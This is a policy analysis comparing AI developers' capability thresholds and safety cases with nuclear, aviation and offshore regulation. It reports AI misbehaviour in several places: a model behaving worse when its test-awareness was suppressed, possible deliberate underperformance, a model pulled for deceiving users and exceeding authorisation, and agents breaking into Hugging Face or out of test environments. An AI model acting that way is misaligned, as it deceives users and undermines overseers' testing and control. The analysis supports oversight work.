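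On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor might be embarrassed but would face no penalty under it.

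### The AI rules beside the three industries

Regulators' powers range from receiving a proposal to replacing it with a rule. The state laws, represented in the table by SB 53 and the RAISE Act, are closest to simply receiving. The EU also starts by receiving proposals but has stronger powers to intervene afterwards.

| Regime | Who writes the limit | Who sees it, and when | Can a regulator refuse the limit? | What follows from a bad or broken limit | Place on the range |
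|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | The applicant | The NRC, before it grants a licence | Yes, and it can add its own | No licence; a shutdown if the operator exceeds a safety limit | Approval, with some replacement |
| Aircraft | The FAA writes most rules; the manufacturer proposes operating figures | The FAA, before it certifies the design | Yes | No certificate; directives or grounding later | Certification, with some replacement |
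| UK offshore | The operator | The regulator, six months before a new production platform starts work | Yes, by refusing the safety case | No operation; suspension later | Acceptance |
| EU AI Act and Code | The developer | The AI Office, within five business days of internal approval | Not directly | Fines, requested safeguards, or restriction of the model | Receipt, with power to intervene |
| California SB 53 | The developer | The public, once the developer publishes it | No | Penalties for breaking the developer's own framework | Receipt |
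| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer | The public and a state office | No | Penalties, higher for repeat violations | Receipt |
| White House accord | The company | An outside auditor and a board committee, as part of internal controls | No | No legal penalty | Short of receipt by a regulator |

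## Which features could carry over to AI capability thresholds

A reactor operator must never exceed a safety limit, whereas AI developers expect their models to pass capability thresholds and say in advance what they will do then. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for each dangerous ability it tracks. The company says it will not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes.

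A capability threshold resembles the line between two reactor operating modes more closely than it resembles a trip setting, because it marks the point where stricter conditions begin to apply. Under the standard specifications for Westinghouse plants, an operator needs one working train of emergency cooling pumps while the reactor water is between 200 and 350 degrees Fahrenheit, and two above that. The operator may go above 350 degrees as often as it likes, provided the second train works. Trip settings and capability thresholds both prompt protective action before harm occurs, but a reactor trip brings the pressure down, whereas a developer that adds filters and monitoring leaves the underlying model as capable as before.

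A regulator would therefore have to review the threshold together with the safeguards required above it. A low threshold that triggers weak safeguards may protect people less than a higher one that triggers strong safeguards. The AI term closest to a safety limit is "red line", which *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines as an ability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards are in place. The paper also notes that people disagree about whether "capability threshold" means the ability alone or the ability together with its safeguards.

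### The argument in six premises

The case for reviewing AI thresholds as regulators review industrial limits depends on six claims:

1. An analyst can derive the likely harm from the quantity that the threshold uses.
2. Developers can measure that quantity reliably.
3. The model that the regulator reviews is the model that people use.
4. The regulator can check the developer's analysis.
5. The regulator can withhold permission.
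6. There is operating experience to learn from.

If all six conditions hold, a regulator could review a capability threshold much as it reviews a pressure limit. Nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil meet these conditions only roughly. For example, the FAA certified the Boeing 787 on a battery failure estimate that two incidents soon discredited. The important question is whether AI falls short by a similar amount or by much more.

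### From a test score to a likely harm

Engineers can explain why a reactor's pressure limit is 2,735 psig because codes and tests connect pressure to the strength of steel. A developer that proposes a threshold for biological weapons has to connect a test score to what a hostile person could do with the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that the company first state how much risk it will accept, then build a risk model, which maps the routes by which an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. The company uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would become too great, and sets the capability threshold there. It should rely mainly on this threshold for decisions because direct estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. The accepted risk should inform the choice of threshold but not determine it.

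Buhl and colleagues want the same connection. In their view, a safety case must show that a model is below the thresholds in its developer's framework and explain why a model below them is safe enough. The two papers share three authors, so their agreement is not independent. American reactor operators already provide this kind of explanation when they write the bases for their specifications.

Few AI companies have published an explanation of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable"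 without defining them by a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the companies may be unable to show that their thresholds are in the right place.

The graders looked for written commitments and did not judge how well companies carried them out, so a company may have a good risk model that it has not described. The scores are also some evidence that companies' unwillingness is only part of the problem. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75 per cent for governance but only 39 per cent for risk analysis. Companies can follow precedents in other industries for governance, but the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

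The deeper difficulty is that making a weapon is deliberate, and an attacker, unlike a steel component, will look for ways round the safety analysis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how users prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

Regulators have accepted limits without a full calculation of harm, such as the American margin for drilling mud. But drillers had decades of experience with mud weights when the government chose that figure. Analysts can defend the claim that a more capable AI model is more dangerous, other things being equal, but they can't yet derive the point at which the danger becomes unacceptable.

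### Measuring what a model can do

METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimates the longest task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In November 2025 it put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a developer had set a threshold at eight hours, METR's result could not have shown whether the model had crossed it. METR attributed the high upper bound to a shortage of long tasks in its test set, a problem that grows as models improve.

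A cautious regulator could compare the upper end of the interval with the threshold, as the NRC proposes to do with the frequency of rare accidents. Errors would then usually be on the safe side, and a false alarm would be less disruptive than at a reactor, because the developer would have to add unnecessary safeguards but would not have to shut anything down. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it applied its stronger biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

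Small changes in a test can also change its result. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments in which minor changes to the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

OpenAI has proposed basing common limits on perplexity, which is easier to compute, along with other tests (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower values are better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in eight has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated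 its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

Even a verified perplexity score would reveal little about a model's weapons capabilities. Quantities that are easy to measure tend to be the least closely related to harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* makes the same point about training compute, and recommends using it only as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look.

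A pressure gauge also has an advantage over AI tests, because the vessel cannot recognise that it is under test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked that it might be undergoing a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one set of automated behaviour checks. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with such remarks, the model behaved badly somewhat more often. OpenAI now advises developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set levels of recognition that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

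These results concern behaviour more than ability, but a model that behaves differently under test might also perform below its ability. OpenAI's 2025 update listed deliberate underperformance as a subject for research, not yet as one of its tracked categories. Testers can train a copy of the model to perform as well as it can, but they can't be certain that the training has worked. A good score proves that the model has an ability, but a poor score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, which is what a developer needs to show when it wants to go without safeguards.

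### Whether the reviewed model is the one in use

The FAA's reviewers missed the danger in the 737 MAX partly because they had assessed an earlier version of MCAS. AI developers change their products much more often than aircraft manufacturers do, by retraining models, connecting new tools and letting users run the models for longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

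Buhl and colleagues illustrate this with a sample safety case that allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and for additional training using about a tenth of the original computation. Once these allowances are used up, the developer must prepare a new case. This resembles the way an American reactor operator uses up a margin, and it has the same weakness, which is that the developer may estimate the allowance badly.

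Short tests, even sound ones, may also be a poor guide to how the finished product behaves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work on long tasks. Staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access. A model that works for days has many more chances to take an unwanted action than one that answers a question and stops.

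Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise most AI safety cases for starting too late. They work in safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases for engines, cars and reactors. They point out that an airliner is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. A developer following that practice would consider during training whether to change the training method so that the model learned less about weapons, and would record its reasons.

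OpenAI has moved some way towards this. In September 2026 its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, which the company called "an aspirational north star". It conceded that each new level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines leave out deployment, so a second argument would have to cover the model's use. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a safety case by stage in this way, because a decision made in training can cause a problem that appears only in use.

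By November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to public release. This answers part of the criticism, but outsiders can't tell whether each review addresses the doubts the previous one left open.

AI is easier to check than a reactor in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model the regulator reviewed and run the same tests on the new version, perhaps overnight. Southern California Edison could not do that with its steam generators. The regulator would still need a rule about which changes require a new review, and it would have trouble keeping track of the tools that customers attach after release.

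### Who could check the work

A regulator needs staff who can tell a weak analysis from a strong one. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine inspection and audit regimes, most of them American, including aircraft certification, financial audits and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the inspecting and auditing where the possible harm was severe, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify.

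On that basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in the model tests that matter most for safety, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms, under public supervision, could audit governance and security and run tests that need only the model's answers. They estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this work, though they call the figure rough. Their comparison shows who does the checking in each industry but doesn't measure who does it best.

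Brundage and colleagues put more weight on private auditors because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise or move fast enough. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which is about the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second level, a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. A regulator that received an AI company's evidence now would therefore have to take part of it on trust.

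The two proposals can be combined, and Brundage and colleagues also want a body with government-approved standards to oversee the auditors. The case for public testers is stronger for biological weapons, because the test material is sensitive and a private auditor that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Boeing's experience as an FAA delegate suggests that this incentive is a concern even when the auditors are competent and honest.

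Checking an AI test can also be simpler than the NRC's confirmatory calculations, because a regulator with access could run the developer's test on the actual model or write questions the developer had never seen. But the regulator would learn only whether the score was right. It would still need experts in biology and terrorism to decide whether the score meant what the developer claimed.

### Who can refuse

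*Establishing AI risk thresholds*, by Özcan, compares AI with the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. In those four, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and a company must show that its product is safe enough. AI companies mainly govern themselves, and both the condition that should trigger a response and the response itself are often loosely defined. Özcan's description of the older industries is broadly right, although Norway's offshore oil operators choose many of their own risk criteria. European law has since given the Commission real powers over AI models, but it can use them only after a developer has written its threshold.

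For now, most decisions to delay training or cancel a release come from the developers themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company was holding back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence about the model's behaviour. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had deceived users more often than its predecessor and had gone beyond what they authorised. Both decisions show that a developer can hold back its own models even when doing so is to its disadvantage.

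OpenAI has also suggested how to make such refusals more likely. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the safety case for a training run, and any one of them should be able to veto it. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This is stronger than the company's framework, which lets its leaders reject the recommendations of an internal safety group. But everyone with a veto would still work for the company that wants to train the model.

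Experts have disagreed about who should make the final decision on thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls regulators the most legitimate body to define acceptable risk, because the public bears much of it. The 166 experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed in autumn 2024 generally thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and authorities could enforce.

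The AI industry is no longer united against mandatory rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. A common rule would also protect a cautious company from losing business to a careless one. However, InfoCom reports that OpenAI's later proposal for common limits did not specify how they would be enforced or what governments would do. A legislature could grant enforcement powers in a single act, but legislation cannot supply a missing risk model.

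### Learning from experience

Nuclear and aviation regulators improved their rules by studying accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI regulators can do the same, because the first serious accident might be irreversible or worldwide. They add that abilities may improve before safeguards do, that a model might conceal what it can do, and that competition rewards speed.

But the older industries also learned from smaller failures, such as the cracked nozzles at Oconee, and AI developers have begun to do the same. OpenAI built new tests from the failures of its long-running model and found that improving the model on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it cut frontier training off from the live internet. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked the finding about the tests, but the approach is sensible.

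The number of incidents regulators can learn from depends on the hazard. There have been many small failures in which models exceeded their instructions or broke out of test environments, but almost none involving biological weapons. Learning from a series of biological attacks would also be unacceptable. A regulator could therefore use incidents to revise a threshold for autonomy much sooner than one for biology. In both cases, it would depend on companies to report incidents.

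### Critics of the comparison

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think that much of the AI literature uses the term without following the method. The usual argument for safety cases in AI is that they have worked in dangerous industries, but this argument fails if AI developers leave out the practices that those industries rely on. They cite a published template in which the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on test evidence alone, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They also object to a proposal to turn successful safety cases into fixed standards, because a safety case is meant to fit one system in one setting.

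These criticisms of the drafts are fair, but they rest on too favorable a view of the older industries, where the evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is weak. Copying the full method would make AI developers' documents more thorough but might not make their models safer.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to the safety case approach as a whole. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort what people believe, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk from the start of development. That is true of a good safety case, but the Nimrod's was the kind Greenblatt fears, because its writers began from the belief that the aircraft was safe.

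Other sceptics, including some participants in the 2024 survey, question whether thresholds are a suitable tool for governing AI, because they are hard to set and measure. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked about this directly, so the survey may overstate how widely thresholds are accepted. But the alternative to a poor threshold is often an unstated one, because a company that releases a model has decided that its abilities are tolerable. A reviewer can criticise that decision more easily when it is in writing.

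### A hypothetical threshold for help with biological weapons

In an invented example, a developer proposes to apply its strongest safeguards once a model more than doubles the share of people with basic biology training who complete harmless laboratory-planning exercises. It gives 60 people a search engine and another 60 the model. Six succeed with the search engine and 11 with the model. The ratio is 1.8, so the developer concludes that the model is below the threshold and needs no stronger safeguards.

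#### Nuclear review

A reviewer trained at the NRC would ask for the bases of the number two. Suppose the government will accept an extra risk of one in 10,000 a year from the model. If a is that extra risk and b is the yearly risk of an attack without the model, the model may multiply the risk by no more than:

1 + a/b

| Yearly risk without the model | Largest acceptable multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 |
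| 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11 |

The developer's threshold is correct for the middle row, far too loose for the top row and stricter than necessary for the bottom row. Nobody knows the risk of an attack without the model to within a factor of ten. The formula also assumes that a model that doubles success in the exercises would double the risk of an attack, and nobody has tested that.

The reviewer would also find that the trial had too few successes to estimate the ratio precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 4.6. Even with 600 people in each group and the same success rates, it would run from about 1.4 to 2.5 and still include the threshold. The nuclear approach therefore cannot get past its first step, the derivation, though it would at least expose the assumption on which the rest depends.

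#### Aviation review

The FAA's special conditions for novel features would not carry over directly to AI capability thresholds, because a special condition takes its level of safety from existing rules, and no such rules exist for AI. A new law would have to set the standard first.

If it did, the developer and the regulator would agree on the trial in the next stage, before anyone ran it. They would settle who takes part, how long they have, which tools they may use and what counts as success, so the developer could not pick the most flattering version afterwards.

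The difficulty would return when the developer had to prove its safeguards worked. Levy and Perl propose a certificate modelled on aviation. A public authority sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of operating conditions, and a statistical test estimates the system's failure rate without access to its internal workings. They demonstrated the test on an automatic braking system for cars. On networks of about 300 artificial neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1 per cent of the true probability.

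Their method treats failures as random and does not claim to cover deliberate attacks. Suppose a safeguard lets through one dangerous request in 1,000. An ordinary user would hardly ever see a failure, but someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of getting through at least once. An attacker who learned from each refusal would do better still. Aviation certification does not carry over to this case because its calculations assume that nobody is trying to make the system fail.

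#### Offshore review

Under the British offshore approach, the developer would write a safety case setting out the threshold, the trial, the safeguards and the alternatives it had rejected. The assessor would not need to agree that two is the right number, but could refuse the case because a trial this small cannot support a decision about risk. The developer would then have to improve the case before release.

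This review would get further than the other two before stalling over whether the developer could reasonably do more. AI has little established good practice to compare with, and a cost-benefit calculation would need the same unknown risk of attack. The British regulator has about six months to assess a new production platform, but thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI was preparing another flagship model less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. An assessment that slow would either delay models for months or finish after their successors were released.

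All three reviewers could reasonably tell the developer to apply the safeguards now and argue about the number later. The trial has not shown that the model is below the threshold, and applying safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary would have only modest drawbacks.

### What a regulator could borrow

Developers could immediately adopt the nuclear practice of stating the basis for each limit, because it requires candour more than new science. Alongside each threshold, a company would describe the harm it is concerned about, the steps by which the capability could lead to that harm, and the assumption it is least sure of. Even a weak explanation would help reviewers decide what to ask about.

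Shared defaults need some agreement between companies. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that in September OpenAI called for standards that would create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body for such standards by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body could more safely start by standardizing how to run a test than by setting what score is dangerous, because a mistaken score would affect every company, like an error in the nuclear industry's standard specifications. Companies that write the default by themselves may also choose what they already do.

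Once a default exists, a company that wants to depart from it can publish its reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a lowering of standards. An AI regulator could also publish its reasons for accepting a departure, as the FAA does.

A test for changes would determine which new versions need another review. Triggers could include a certain amount of further training, access to new tools, longer periods of unsupervised work or the removal of a safeguard. The regulator should compare each version with the last one it reviewed, so that small changes do not accumulate unnoticed, as they can at reactors under section 50.59.

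| Feature | Condition it needs | Does AI meet the condition? | When could a regulator use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated bases | The developer can explain how the threshold relates to harm | Partly; it can state its reasoning but cannot yet derive the number | Now |
| Shared defaults | Companies measure the same thing in the same way | Not yet; a standards body is only planned | With changes: test methods first, threshold values later |
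| Published departures | There is a default to depart from, and readers can see the reasons | Partly; companies can explain revisions to their own frameworks, but there is no common default | Now for a company's own revisions; with changes for departures from a common default |
| Change tests | The regulator can identify the reviewed version and tell when a new one differs enough to matter | Partly; developers can keep exact copies, but nobody has agreed which changes matter | With changes: fixed triggers, counted from the last reviewed version |
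| Independent verification | Checkers have access, skill and no stake in the answer | Partly; they can repeat tests but cannot rule out deception by the company | With changes: public testers for the most dangerous abilities |
| Power to impose | The law lets a regulator refuse or replace a threshold, and the regulator can defend its own figure | No; existing laws do not give that power directly, and the evidence for any particular figure is weak | Not yet for threshold values |
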